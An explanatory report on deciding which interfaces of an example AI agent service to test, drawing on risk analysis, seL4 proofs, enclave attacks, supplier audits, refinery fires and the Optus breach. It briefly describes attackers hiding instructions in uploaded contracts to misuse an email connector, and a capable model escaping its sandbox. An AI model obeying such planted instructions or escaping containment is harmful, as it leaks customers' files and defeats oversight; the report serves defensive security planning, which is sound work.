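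Other problems come from what the attacker knows. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine experts who rank five possible attacks by likelihood. The attacker learns of the ranking and avoids the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which seem too unlikely to work. The attacker therefore chooses the third. The ranking is now wrong because the attacker learned of it, and the two attacks that the experts called most likely have no chance of happening.

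A secret ranking can mislead too. In another of their examples, an attacker will choose between target A, where an attack has a 30% chance of success, and target B, where it has a 60% chance. A successful attack on either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, cutting the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, cutting them to 200,000. Since B looks better to the attacker, the formula leads the defender to protect only B.

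But suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether an attack on B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker attacks B. Otherwise the attacker tries A, and succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection for B saves 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 lives on average. Light protection for both saves 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000. Spreading the protection saves more lives here because the attacker learns whether B is vulnerable before choosing a target, while the defender has to plan without knowing. Attackers on AI systems can often learn this kind of thing easily, for instance by opening an account and trying things.

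Past incidents can also point the wrong way. Brown and Cox give these invented records of successful attacks:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works better than A for both groups, and looks safe only because skilled attackers have rarely tried it. A defender who sees only the bottom row would therefore strengthen the defences against A. If that pushes skilled attackers towards B, more attacks will succeed. The example company would make the same mistake if it ranked the package service low because its logs showed only failed, clumsy attempts.

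Barry Ezell, who had defended the formula in an earlier paper with colleagues, objected that small invented examples don't prove that the critics' own methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim, and that nobody had shown that the formula does better than chance. They are right about the logic, but their examples can't show how often the formula misleads in practice.

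These objections also apply to the worked ranking above. The 0.2 for misuse of the email connector is a guess about how many attackers will try and how many will succeed, and the approval check's risk achievement worth of 11 depends on that guess.

### Ranking by consequence

The usual reply is that a company can rank interfaces without estimating the probability of an attack. Freeman and colleagues assume that the attacker already has physical and network access, every credential, an understanding of the equipment, and the necessary tools and expertise. They then compare events by how much damage each would do.

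Initial assessments under IEC 62443 work similarly, according to the ISA Global Cybersecurity Alliance, because they set the likelihood of an attack to one and look at the worst case. Specialists disagree about the later, detailed assessment. Some would keep the likelihood at one, since nobody can estimate it accurately, while others prefer a cautious estimate based on the skill and access an attack would require.

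The example company can apply this idea by setting the probability of the attacker's steps to 1. Anyone who can get a contract uploaded can keep trying hidden instructions, so the probability that someone misuses the email connector becomes 1, and the total risk rises to 0.035. A leak would then be certain if either the approval check or the package service failed completely. Both now have a risk achievement worth of 29, which ties them for first place. The check was previously a distant second at 11 because that calculation assumed attackers might not try.

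The company can reach the same result without probabilities by counting the safeguards that would remain after each failure. A failure of the package service or the approval check would leave none, while a failure of the sandbox or the filter would leave one.

To break ties between interfaces, Freeman and colleagues rate an event's damage as none, low, medium or high on several criteria. Their examples for power companies include the area affected, the length of the outage, safety, cost, how widely the company uses the targeted technology, and whether it could trust the system again after repairs. An attack on the package service would rate badly on the last two, because the service supplies the same stored components to every customer's sandbox and the company might not know afterward which copies to trust. An unapproved email would usually expose one customer's files.

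The ratings are converted into scores of 0, 1, 3 and 5. These scores have the same weakness as those in a risk matrix, so comparing interfaces on each criterion is safer than relying on small differences in their total scores.

Ranking by consequence can direct testers to an interface where a failure would be terrible but hardly anyone could cause one, while another interface fails every month and does moderate harm. It also doesn't show what the company should do about the interface at the top. Brown and Cox prefer that defenders calculate where spending does the most good. In the original example, adding a second safeguard behind the package service that failed 5% of the time would cut that path's risk from 0.01 to 0.0005 and halve the total risk, assuming that the two fail independently. Testing the package service could not guarantee that reduction, though it might show that the second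 safeguard was urgent.

### Exposure, change and the age of evidence

The company now has two groups of interfaces, those whose failure leaves no safeguard and those whose failure leaves one. The fifth step puts each group in order. Suppose the company's records show the following:

| Interface | Safeguard left if it fails | Who can reach it | Latest change | Latest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Package service | None | Any program in a sandbox | Two months ago | Never |
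| Approval check | None | Anyone who can get a contract uploaded | March, when engineers rewrote the connector | January |
| Network filter | Sandbox | Any program that escapes the sandbox | Last week | Last month |
| Sandbox | Network filter | Any customer's program | Six months ago | Last month |
| Email connector | Approval check | Anyone who can get a contract uploaded | March | January |

The package service comes first because nobody has ever tested it and a failure could affect every customer. The approval check is close behind because the version tested in January no longer exists. In the second group, the filter goes ahead of the sandbox because an engineer has changed the filter since its last test. The connector comes last, even though people misuse it most often, because the company already assumes attackers will misuse it successfully, and another test confirming this would change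 little. Brown and Cox make the general point that information has no value if it can't change a decision.

Exposure, change and age should reorder interfaces only within a group. Otherwise, a page that the company updates daily and anyone can visit could keep ranking above the package service. Within a group, these facts should count for more than the difference between a risk achievement worth of 6 and one of 3.4, because the company can look up the date of a test or a settings change in its records, while the 6 and the 3.4 come from made-up probabilities.

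The order also changes during testing. Once testers have spent two weeks on the package service without finding a way through, the service stays in the first group, but the approval check moves ahead of it in the queue.

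## When an interface may be left untested

The example company's testers will spend this quarter on the package service and the approval check, so the company will rely on most of its other interfaces without a current test. That can be the right decision, because testing a sound interface leaves less time for testing a weak one. Suppose two weeks of testing has a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw if one exists. If interface A has a 1% chance of containing such a flaw and interface B has a 20% chance, two weeks of testing has a 0.5% chance of finding one in A and a 10% chance in B. Testing A first makes sense only if its flaw would do more than 20 times as much damage as B's.

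Nobody could test everything, even with unlimited time, because every test relies on something untested. When testers check whether the network filter blocks a connection, they trust the program that reports the result, the operating system underneath and the processor that runs both. They could test those too, but only with other tools they would have to trust. *What the Proofs Assume*, by the developers of the seL4 operating-system kernel, explains that even mathematical proofs rest on assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means.

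Every company leaves some interfaces untested. The 1% figure for interface A still needs evidence. When that evidence isn't a test, it is usually a mathematical proof, a hardware guarantee, a supplier's certificate or a long record without incidents.

### Mathematical proof

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. If the example company built its sandbox on seL4, a customer's program would have to get past the kernel to read another customer's files directly.

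The developers wrote a specification of what the kernel should do, and a computer checked their proof that about 10,000 lines of code do exactly that. In some versions the proof extends to the machine code that the processor runs, so nobody has to trust the compiler. Further proofs show that, on a correctly configured system, one program can't change another's data, interfere with its use of resources or read its information without permission. A proof covers every input that its model allows, which is more than testers can try.

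seL4's developers report no functional defects in the kernel's verified code since they finished the main proof in 2009. This is their own count, but over the same years they found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. They also cite independent researchers who used about six years of processor time to look for errors in CompCert, a compiler with a similar proof. The researchers found no case in which its latest version produced wrong code, though they found such cases in every other compiler they tested.

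The developers also publish what the proof takes for granted:

| Assumption | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of low-level code for ARM processors are correct | A mistake where programs enter and leave the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | The kernel starts in a state that the proof doesn't cover |
| The hardware works as the model predicts, and nobody has tampered with it | A fault changes the kernel's memory |
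| Devices that write directly to memory behave properly | A network card overwrites the kernel |
| Programs can't learn secrets from timing | One program works out another's data from how long operations take |

An attacker can target the assumptions behind a proof. Murray (2018) cites row-hammer attacks, in which a program accesses the same memory so often that neighbouring bits change. The proof remains mathematically valid, but the real memory doesn't behave as the model assumes.

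The company's own settings matter just as much. The proof that one program can't alter another's data doesn't apply if an engineer has given the first program write access to that data. Some versions of seL4 have no proof, so a company could choose the kernel for its proof and then run a version without one. The developers have found defects in unverified versions for multicore processors and for hardware virtualisation, both of which are common in data centres.

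A proof is therefore a good reason to leave the verified code untested and spend the time on settings, device drivers and start-up code. The seL4 developers still run hundreds of tests for every code change, partly to check unverified code and partly to confirm that the specification describes what they wanted. The second purpose matters to the example company because its engineers have given the sandbox permission to use the package service. Even if a perfect kernel enforced that permission, an attacker could still use the package service to escape the sandbox.

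### Hardware guarantees

A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area in which the hardware encrypts a program's memory so that other software on the machine can't read it. Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* explains that enclaves appeal to cloud customers because these customers send their data to servers they don't control. In confidential AI computing, for example, a customer can have a model process contracts inside an enclave on a rented server. Before sending the contracts, the customer's software requests an *attestation*, a statement signed with a secret key in the hardware that the right program is running in a genuine enclave.

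In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack on enclaves from Intel and AMD. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker needs physical access to the server to place a device between its processor and memory. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the equipment costs less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. The researchers extracted secret keys, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with an attestation key can sign a false statement, so a customer's check would succeed even if the AI model was running unprotected. Two other attacks on enclaves had been published a few weeks earlier.

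A *threat model* is a description of the attackers that a product should withstand. Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks of this kind from theirs, so the researchers didn't disprove the companies' stated guarantee. SC Media reports that neither company intends to issue a fix. The research showed that an attack outside the guarantee was far cheaper than people had thought, and that a customer might not be able to detect it remotely.

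The exclusion may make little difference to a company that keeps its servers in a locked room and worries about attackers on the internet. But some customers choose enclaves so that they don't have to trust data centre staff, who can reach the hardware. These customers should write down the assumption as "nobody with access to this building will attack the server". The evidence for it would come from an audit of locks, visitor records and staff checks, because no test of the processor could support it.

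### A supplier's certificate

Software suppliers often offer a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines the supplier's controls against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' body. Before relying on one, a buyer has to find out which product, period and subcontractors the auditor examined.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) answers the first of these questions with a table showing which of three audit programmes cover each of eight enterprise products. Only two of the three cover ChatGPT Business. A buyer who knew only that OpenAI had passed all three audits could easily assume that each one covered every product.

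The period a SOC 2 report covers depends on its type. The *2025 SOC 2 Type 1 Report* (2025) from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, covers whether METR's controls were suitably designed on 1 August 2025. A Type 2 report is needed to show whether controls worked over the following months.

METR rents its servers from Amazon Web Services, and many suppliers have a similar arrangement. AICPA (2022) explains that the audited company's management may choose whether to include a subcontractor or carve it out. With a carve-out, according to the accounting firm Schneider Downs, the report describes the controls the company expects its subcontractor to have, but the auditor doesn't examine the subcontractor's services. A supplier could therefore receive a clean report even if the auditor never examined the security of the machines that hold its customers' files.

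Evaluators can also miss a flaw in a product they did examine. Germany's cybersecurity agency certified security chips and their software, which were later found to have EUCLEAK, a weakness that can let an attacker obtain a secret signing key. heise online's *EUCLEAK* reports that some of these products needed new software and a new certificate.

A case from March 2026 is closer to the example company's package service. LiteLLM is a software component that programs use to send requests to different AI models. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, on the Mozilla.ai blog, puts its downloads at over 95 million a month. On 24 March, two versions on the public package index contained code that stole passwords and cloud credentials. According to TechInformed, LiteLLM stated on its website that it had SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. The press reported that Delve, a compliance company,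 had handled the certification work. In answer to an anonymous post, Delve had already denied issuing "fake" reports and said that independent auditors issue the final ones. LiteLLM announced that it would get certified again.

Even if the original audits were sound, a buyer would have needed to ask whether they covered the process that turns LiteLLM's source code into a package. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says its new release process has isolated environments and stronger security gates, which suggests the old process was weak in those areas. Reading the source code might not have helped either, because a package can contain code that its published source doesn't.

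It is still reasonable not to retest routine matters that a certificate covers, such as whether a supplier closes the accounts of people who leave. The certificate's scope statement also shows testers what the auditor left out, which remains untested.

### A long record without incidents

A record without incidents is evidence only if a flaw would probably have caused an incident that somebody noticed. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that its network filter has a serious flaw. Let q be the chance that such a flaw would have led to a known incident by now. If there has been no incident, the chance of a flaw becomes:

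0.1(1 − q) / [0.1(1 − q) + 0.9]

If there is a 30% chance that anyone has tried to exploit the flaw, and a 20% chance that the company would have noticed, q is 6%. The chance of a flaw then falls only from 10% to 9.5%, however many years the record covers. If q were 90%, it would fall to 1.1%. The company should therefore look for signs that someone has tried to get past the filter, such as blocked connections in a log. If the log shows none, the clean record is almost no evidence that the filter is secure.

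In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft, XV230, caught fire after refuelling in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry report, as quoted in the London Review of Books, describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

That record wasn't clean, and conditions had changed. In a later speech to an oil and gas conference, published by the Judiciary of England and Wales, Haddon-Cave said that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. The aircraft were also getting older, and the air force had begun to use them more heavily. An AI company's record can lose its value faster, for example if a new model is much better at escaping the sandbox than the one that ran there for the past three years.

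### Assumption-based planning and safety cases

Researchers at RAND developed a method for the US Army that begins with the assumptions behind an existing plan. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), an assumption is important if the plan would have to change significantly without it. James Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the term *load-bearing* for these and *vulnerable* for any that future events could overturn. Planners concentrate on assumptions that are both, and prepare three things for each:

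- A *signpost* is a warning that the assumption is failing.
- A *shaping action* makes the assumption more likely to hold.
- A *hedging action* prepares for its failure.

Dewar's signpost for a dinner on a restaurant patio is the weather forecast. Booking ahead is a shaping action because it makes a table more likely. Arranging to borrow a neighbour's car in case one's own breaks down is a hedging action. For the network filter, the company could require two engineers to approve every rule change as a shaping action, and keep unneeded customer files out of the sandbox as a hedging action.

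Dewar warns that an assumption can become so routine in an organisation that nobody feels able to question it. He suggests showing outsiders the list and telling them that it has all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which invites them to add an obvious one that is missing. In late 2000, his team pointed out to a manufacturer's head of planning that its plans assumed continued economic growth. The market fell before the manufacturer had fully considered the alternative, though Dewar says the company was less surprised than it would have been otherwise. There is little evidence of such benefits. Dewar acknowledges that the surprises the method has prevented are difficult to count, and the 1993 report's main evidence is that planners found the method useful.

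Safety engineers record assumptions more formally in a *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw safety cases, each assumption has its own symbol next to the claim that depends on it. The example company might claim that code in the sandbox can't reach the internet, and attach the assumption that every route out passes through the filter or the package service. If somebody finds the forgotten debugging connection, a reviewer can see at once that the claim no longer holds, even though the filter works.

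### Five conditions for leaving an interface untested

Combining these methods with the idea of backup from nuclear safety gives five conditions for a justified assumption:

1. Someone has written it down as a claim that could turn out to be false. "The filter is secure" is too vague.
2. One named person owns it, and has the authority to order a test or shut the interface down.
3. The record names a sign that would show the assumption to be false.
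4. It has an expiry date, after which the company must test the interface or justify the assumption again.
5. Its failure alone would not cause the worst harm.

According to the 1993 report, a signpost must be unambiguous and must not result from a deliberate attempt to mislead. An attacker who breaks the filter will try to suppress the alarm, so the signpost should come from a source the same attacker can't easily reach.

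"Alone" in the fifth condition has to refer to a single cause, so the sandbox doesn't count as backup for the filter if one stolen password lets an attacker past both.

Some assumptions can't meet the fifth condition. A flaw in the processor might defeat the sandbox, the filter and the approval check together, and the company can neither test the processor thoroughly nor do without one. The company should keep such exceptions few, have a senior manager accept each one, and limit the damage where it can, for instance by running its most sensitive customers' workloads on separate machines.

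The company's filter, logs and package service give three different results:

| | Network filter | Logs | Package service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Sandboxes can connect only to listed addresses | Every email and connection leaves a record that nobody can secretly alter | Code in a sandbox can't use the service to reach the internet or another customer |
| Owner | Network engineer | Head of security | Engineer who runs the service |
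| Sign that the claim is false | A test program reaches a forbidden address | A planted event is missing | A stored component differs from the original |
| Expiry | Next rule change or end of quarter | Next change to the logging software or end of quarter | None until there is evidence for the claim |
| Harm if it fails alone | None while the sandbox holds | Other failures go unnoticed | Customers' files leak |
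| Decision | Retest briefly, then assume secure | Assume complete, with a daily check | Test now |

An engineer changed the filter last week, after its latest test, so it needs a short retest. It can then go untested until the end of the quarter, as long as nobody changes a rule and the test program keeps running.

Although a failure in the logs would do little direct harm, they need extra care because the company may depend on them to notice that other assumptions have failed. Any sign that the logs themselves have failed must therefore come from outside them. The head of security could send one harmless email a day and check from a separate machine that it appears in the logs. This check supports only the claim that the logs are complete. If they also contain the text of customers' contracts, anyone who copies the logs has that text too, and the fifth condition fails. The company could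 solve this by logging only names, times and addresses.

The package service fails the fifth condition outright, and no test, proof or audit supports the claim. Attacks outside the company also weaken it. A later *Security Update* from LiteLLM describes an attack on a package from the AI company Mistral, part of a campaign that also hit 42 packages from TanStack and 65 from UiPath. Malicious components like these could enter the package service from the internet, without a customer's program altering a stored copy. Comparing each component with its original would reveal an altered copy but not a component that was malicious when it arrived.

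If the testers couldn't test the service this quarter, the company could change the design so that one failure did less harm. One machine would fetch components from the internet, and a separate machine for each customer would serve copies that sandboxes could read but not change. Dewar warns that a new plan brings new assumptions. Here the company would be assuming that the link between the machines carries traffic in only one direction, which leaves much less to test than the whole service.

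### Whether the records become paperwork

One objection is that busy engineers will copy last quarter's entries, change the dates and sign. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft shows that this can happen even when lives depend on the result. Before the accident, contractors had spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on it, and the inquiry called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says the inquiry described the work as "archaeological" because people gathered old documents to show that the aircraft was safe, when they should have been looking for ways it wasn't.

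Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes Haddon-Cave as saying that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft. Nobody can test that claim, but it is plausible because the leaks were already known. In a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that building a safety case can be tedious or rewarding, depending on people's attitude.

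A company can't rely on people's attitudes, so neglecting a record should have consequences. When an assumption expires, the interface should automatically return to the testing queue. To renew the assumption, the owner should have to provide new evidence as well as a signature, such as a blocked attempt or a planted fault that set off the alarm. The company can limit the work by writing full records only for assumptions whose failure would remove a safeguard. These would probably fit on one page. If a year of reviews has never led to a test, a repair or a rejected assumption, the records have probably become a formality, and the company should treat those interfaces as untested without justification.

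## When a test of one part says something about a similar part

The example company has tested its developer API but not its batch API. Both accept a customer's files and return the agent's answers, so an engineer might argue that the batch API doesn't need its own test:

1. The developer API passed.
2. The batch API does the same job.
3. Therefore the batch API would pass too.

This argument also assumes that the two interfaces are alike in whatever could make them fail. *Functionally similar parts* do the same job but may differ in material, code, settings or access rights. Suppose a test of the developer API showed that one customer's password can't open another customer's files. That API checks the password each time it fetches a file. The batch API works overnight, so it might check the password once, when the requests arrive, and then fetch files using its own access to every customer's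 folder. The test wouldn't cover that second step.

A test of one part gives the strongest evidence about another when the two are nearly identical. But nearly identical parts make poor backups for each other because they can fail for the same reason, as the three nuclear valves could when they were needed to open.

### The uniformity hypothesis

Software testers make this inference constantly, because most programs accept far more inputs than anyone could try. They divide the inputs into classes, try one or two from each class, and assume that the program handles the rest of the class in the same way. Bernot, Gaudel and Marre (1991), in *Software Testing based on Formal Specifications*, call this assumption the *uniformity hypothesis*. If φ(v) is a statement that should be true for every value v in a class, the hypothesis is:

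If φ(v₀) is true for one tested value v₀, then φ(v) is true for every v in the class.

They admit that this is a strong hypothesis and may seem unreasonable, but point out that testers often rely on it without stating it. They want testers to write down their hypotheses, because a successful set of tests shows that a program is correct only if those hypotheses are true. Stronger hypotheses require fewer tests. The strongest hypothesis is that the program is correct, and it requires no tests. A company that leaves an interface untested because "it's secure" is relying on a hypothesis of that kind.

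Testers can make the hypothesis more reasonable by using narrower classes. Bernot and colleagues give the example of a program that checks whether a list of numbers is in ascending order. They divide the lists into four classes, according to whether the first two numbers are in order and whether the list from the second number onwards is in order. The lists 1-2-3, 1-3-2, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1 each belong to a different class. Of these, a faulty program that compared only the first two numbers would fail only on 1-3-2. A tester who treated all lists of three numbers as one class and tried one of the four at random would have a 75% chance of missing the fault.

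Testers who choose narrow classes without looking at the code can still miss a fault. Bernot and colleagues describe a program that stores items in a stack and should report the top one. It gives a wrong answer only when someone has removed an item and then added exactly one. The specification gives no reason to treat that sequence as a special case, but a tester who read the code would see it.

Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, criticise the confidence that people draw from such tests. They call a class *homogeneous* if the program either succeeds on every input in it or fails on every one. One test is enough for a homogeneous class. But to know that a class is homogeneous, the tester would have to know how the program handles every input in it, which amounts to proving the program correct or incorrect. In practice, people find out that a class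 wasn't homogeneous when an untested input fails.

They also calculate that testers need about 4.6 million successful tests, with inputs drawn at random from normal use, to be 99% confident that a program fails less than once in a million uses. One successful test in each of 100 classes supports only the claim that the program fails less than about once in 25 uses, and choosing the classes cleverly doesn't make up for running so few tests.

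In Hamlet and Taylor's simulations, making the classes more homogeneous helped surprisingly little. Dividing inputs into classes had a clear advantage only when it directed more tests to places where failures were likely. They therefore propose *suspicion testing*, which concentrates on code that the least experienced programmer wrote, that has failed before, that engineers changed late, or that makes its designer uneasy. They still consider classes good for finding missing features and looking for rare, catastrophic failures, but they object to treating a few passes as evidence about the rest of the class.

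### The Richmond refinery fire

On 6 August 2012, a pipe burst at Chevron's oil refinery in Richmond, California, after inspectors had measured the wall of the fitting next to it and found no urgent problem. *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) is the final report on the accident by the CSB, the US agency that investigates chemical accidents. The pipe released hot oil, some of which formed a cloud of vapour that surrounded 19 employees and caught fire about two minutes later. All 19 escaped, one of them through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries, and about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment in the following weeks.

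The cause was *sulfidation corrosion*, in which sulphur compounds in hot oil react with the iron in steel and thin the pipe wall. Carbon steel with less than 0.10% silicon can corrode up to 16 times faster than steel with more. Before the mid-1980s, manufacturers made refinery pipe to several specifications, and the one for this pipe set no minimum for silicon. The 52-inch-long section that burst contained 0.01% silicon. The elbow just upstream contained 0.16% and had thinned much less, although the same oil flowed through both. CSB's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Fire* (2013), an interim report, also reports that the section had lost about 90% of its wall thickness near the rupture since 1976.

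The refinery had 19 permanent points for measuring wall thickness on this 8-inch pipe. Most of the older points were on elbows and other fittings, because turbulence usually removes metal fastest there. But manufacturing methods generally leave more silicon in fittings than in straight pipe, so fittings often resist this type of corrosion better. There was a point on the elbow next to the section that burst, but none on that section. In 2011 the refinery added 12 points on straight sections and again put none on the one that later burst.

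In 2002, an inspector was supervising contractors as they measured the elbow. A recent company study had made him curious about the straight pipe, so he had them measure that too, about a foot from the elbow on each side. The section had already lost about a third of its wall thickness. This result went into a note in the inspection database, but not into the part that tracked corrosion, and nobody measured the section again.

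Even a properly recorded measurement would have needed a follow-up. The 2002 reading showed a loss of a third of the wall in 26 years. At that rate, the section would have lost less than half by 2012, but the actual loss near the rupture was about twice the projected amount. The 2002 reading may have come from a spot that thinned more slowly. Chevron's corrosion manual also warned that gradual increases in temperature or sulphur could speed up corrosion before anyone noticed.

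Readings from the regular points suggested that the pipe could run safely until 2016. Planners of the refinery's maintenance shutdowns used those readings when they rejected requests to replace it in 2007 and 2011. In 2009, Chevron's metallurgists recommended that refineries inspect every component of such pipes, meaning every piece between two welds. The conditions in this pipe put it in their highest priority group, but the refinery never did the full inspection.

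A sample of components couldn't have replaced that inspection, because silicon could differ from one component to the next and inspectors couldn't see from the outside which ones had too little. Many portable instruments couldn't measure silicon well enough, and older plants usually lacked the manufacturers' records. Inspectors had to send shavings from each component to a laboratory, or measure each wall after enough years for the differences to show. It wasn't safe to assume that a skipped component had enough silicon, since six of the 12 samples that investigators took from this pipe and the neighbouring 12-inch pipe had less than 0.10%.

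Inspection was therefore adequate only if it covered every component. CSB prefers replacing carbon steel with steel that contains at least 9% chromium, which corrodes more slowly and more evenly across components, so the refinery wouldn't have to find every weak piece.

During the 2011 shutdown, inspectors found the 12-inch pipe so thin that the refinery had to replace much of it. This was a warning about the 8-inch pipe, because both were made to the same steel specification, carried the same oil and ran in similar, though not identical, conditions. Staff nevertheless concluded from the available readings that all the uninspected parts of the 8-inch pipe could stay in service. They relied on good readings from the elbows to judge the straight sections, and didn't treat the thinning of the 12-inch pipe as a reason to check those sections.

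### The El Segundo refinery fire

On 2 October 2025, a pipe failed at another Chevron refinery in California, in El Segundo, and started a fire that took until about seven the next morning to put out. The pipe carried hot hydrocarbons from a furnace to a distillation column. Chevron's investigation attributed the failure to a form of sulfidation corrosion that the industry doesn't widely understand.

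Smaller pipes from the furnace joined a 16-inch pipe, which failed where its wall had thinned opposite one of these joints. The refinery had no measuring point there or at similar places along the same line. Inspectors had used the inspection plan for ordinary sulfidation, which called for fewer points than the correct plan. According to Chevron, the correct plan would have made a point at that spot more likely, but the refinery could have followed it without adding one.

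Two readings about three feet away met the company's definition of a threat to the pipe, but nobody wrote the recommendation that should have followed. Chevron says a wider inspection could have found the thin wall, but might not have.

Specialists had known for decades that silicon mattered, but the Richmond refinery failed to act on their advice. At El Segundo, the important difference was a position on the pipe that the refinery hadn't thought to measure. Comparing two parts can therefore miss an important difference, because people check only the differences they have thought to list.

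Chevron's investigators recommended checking similar furnace pipes across the company. They said that where nobody has inspected the side opposite a joint, refineries should measure at least one such place, or more if their inspection plan requires a larger share. A refinery that measures one place and finds it thin has good reason to measure the others, but if that place is sound, the refinery learns little about the others unless it also knows that corrosion acts on all of them alike.

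### The Optus data breach

A case against the Australian telecoms company Optus involves two web addresses that led to the same API. techpartner.news' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* reports the allegations of ACMA, Australia's communications regulator:

| Date | What ACMA alleges |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A change to the code weakens the API's access control |
| June 2020 | Optus opens one of the addresses, a subdomain, to the internet |
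| August 2021 | Optus finds and fixes the error on its main domain, but not on the subdomain |
| 17–20 September 2022 | An attacker obtains customers' personal information through the subdomain |
| 21 September 2022 | Optus takes the subdomain's connection to the API offline |

The breach exposed the data of more than 9.5 million current and former customers, according to the court filing quoted in Cyber Daily. CPO Magazine reports that ACMA believes Optus could have caught the error just after the 2018 change, when the subdomain went online in 2020, and when engineers found the same error on the main domain in 2021. The subdomain was dormant and Optus didn't need it. Mi3 quotes the regulator's claim that the attack needed no advanced skills or inside knowledge, only "a simple process of trial and error".

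These claims remain allegations. ACMA is seeking civil penalties, and in June 2026 its website still described the case as before the Federal Court of Australia. At the first case management hearing, Optus still hadn't handed over Deloitte's report on the breach, despite losing an appeal over the report's confidentiality, according to Capital Brief's *ACMA presses for Optus data breach report in Federal Court*. In 2025, Australia's privacy commissioner started a separate penalty case over the breach, according to techpartner.news' *ACMA takes Optus Mobile to court over 2025 Triple Zero outage*.

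If ACMA is right, the main domain and the subdomain had the same error until August 2021, when engineers repaired only the main domain. Before the repair, a good test of the main domain would have revealed the fault they shared. Afterwards, the main domain would have passed that test even though the subdomain would have failed it. Testing a repaired part can therefore be misleading about similar parts, unless engineers make the same repair everywhere.

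### The arithmetic of sampling

An *endpoint* is an address where an API accepts one kind of request, such as "list my files" or "delete this file". Suppose the company's developer API has 24 endpoints, two of them don't check whose file a customer is asking for, and testers pick six endpoints at random. The chance that they miss both faulty ones is:

(18 × 17) / (24 × 23) = 55%

The numerator counts the ways to place the two faults among the 18 untested endpoints, and the denominator counts the ways to place them among all 24. The table gives the chance of missing every fault for other numbers:

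| Faulty endpoints out of 24 | Testing 6 | Testing 12 | Testing 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| 2 | 55% | 24% | 5% |
| 4 | 29% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 8 | 6% | Under 0.1% | 0% |

A small sample will probably reveal a fault that a third of the endpoints share, but it will probably miss one that affects only one or two. An attacker's program can try all 24 endpoints in minutes. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of two faulty endpoints, the company would have to test 19 of the 24, so it might as well test them all.

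The calculation also assumes that testers choose endpoints at random. They often choose ones that are easy to reach or that they already have scripts for, just as most of Richmond's older measuring points were on fittings. If both faulty endpoints are old and unused, and testers pick only popular ones, they will miss both every time.

Choosing endpoints deliberately can also work better than choosing them at random. Suppose the testers follow Hamlet and Taylor's advice and list the eight endpoints that worry them most, because engineers rushed a change or nobody remembers who wrote them. If both faults are among those eight, testing six of them misses both only 4% of the time. If neither fault is on the list, the tests will always miss both. A sensible compromise is to test mostly suspicious endpoints and pick the rest at random from the others.

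### Why a failure tells more than a pass

A pass on one part is usually weak evidence that a similar part is sound, while a failure is a strong reason to check every similar part. To see why, suppose that the developer API and the batch API share some code, with a 5% chance of a serious flaw. Each API also has its own settings, with another 5% chance of a flaw. If these chances are independent, the batch API has a 9.75% chance of being faulty before anyone tests anything. The company then tests only the developer API, with a test that finds every flaw:

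| Result for the developer API | Chance that the batch API is faulty |
|---|---|
| No test yet | 9.75% |
| Pass | 5% |
| Failure | 54% |

A pass rules out a flaw in the shared code but leaves a 5% chance that the batch API's own settings are wrong. After a failure, there is a 51% chance that the shared code is flawed, in which case the batch API is faulty too. The possibility that its own settings are wrong adds about three percentage points to the chance that the batch API is faulty.

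A weaker test makes the difference larger. If the test finds only half of all faults, a pass lowers the batch API's chance of being faulty to only 7.5%, but a failure still raises it to 54%. An imperfect test can miss faults, but any fault it finds is real as long as it doesn't raise false alarms.

The percentages are invented, but the pattern follows from a general rule. Before the test, the possible rise in the estimate multiplied by its probability must equal the possible fall multiplied by its probability. The less likely result therefore changes the estimate more. In this example, a pass is about nine times as likely as a failure, so a failure changes the estimate about nine times as much. If most interfaces were faulty, a pass would change it more.

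A failure carries over to a similar part more readily than a pass does, partly because the second part has to share only the cause of the first part's failure. For a pass to carry over, the second part must resemble the first in everything that could make it fail.

Engineers may be unable to inspect everything each time something breaks, and sometimes the cause affects only one part, such as a mistyped setting on one server. But once they know the cause, they can look for that fault alone, which usually takes much less work than a full test. If ACMA is right, Optus's engineers already knew in August 2021 what the coding error looked like, and would have needed to look for it only at other addresses that used the same code. Checking was harder at Richmond, where workers had to remove insulation and usually had to wait for a shutdown to measure such hot pipes. But the refinery was already shut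 down when inspectors found the thin 12-inch pipe.

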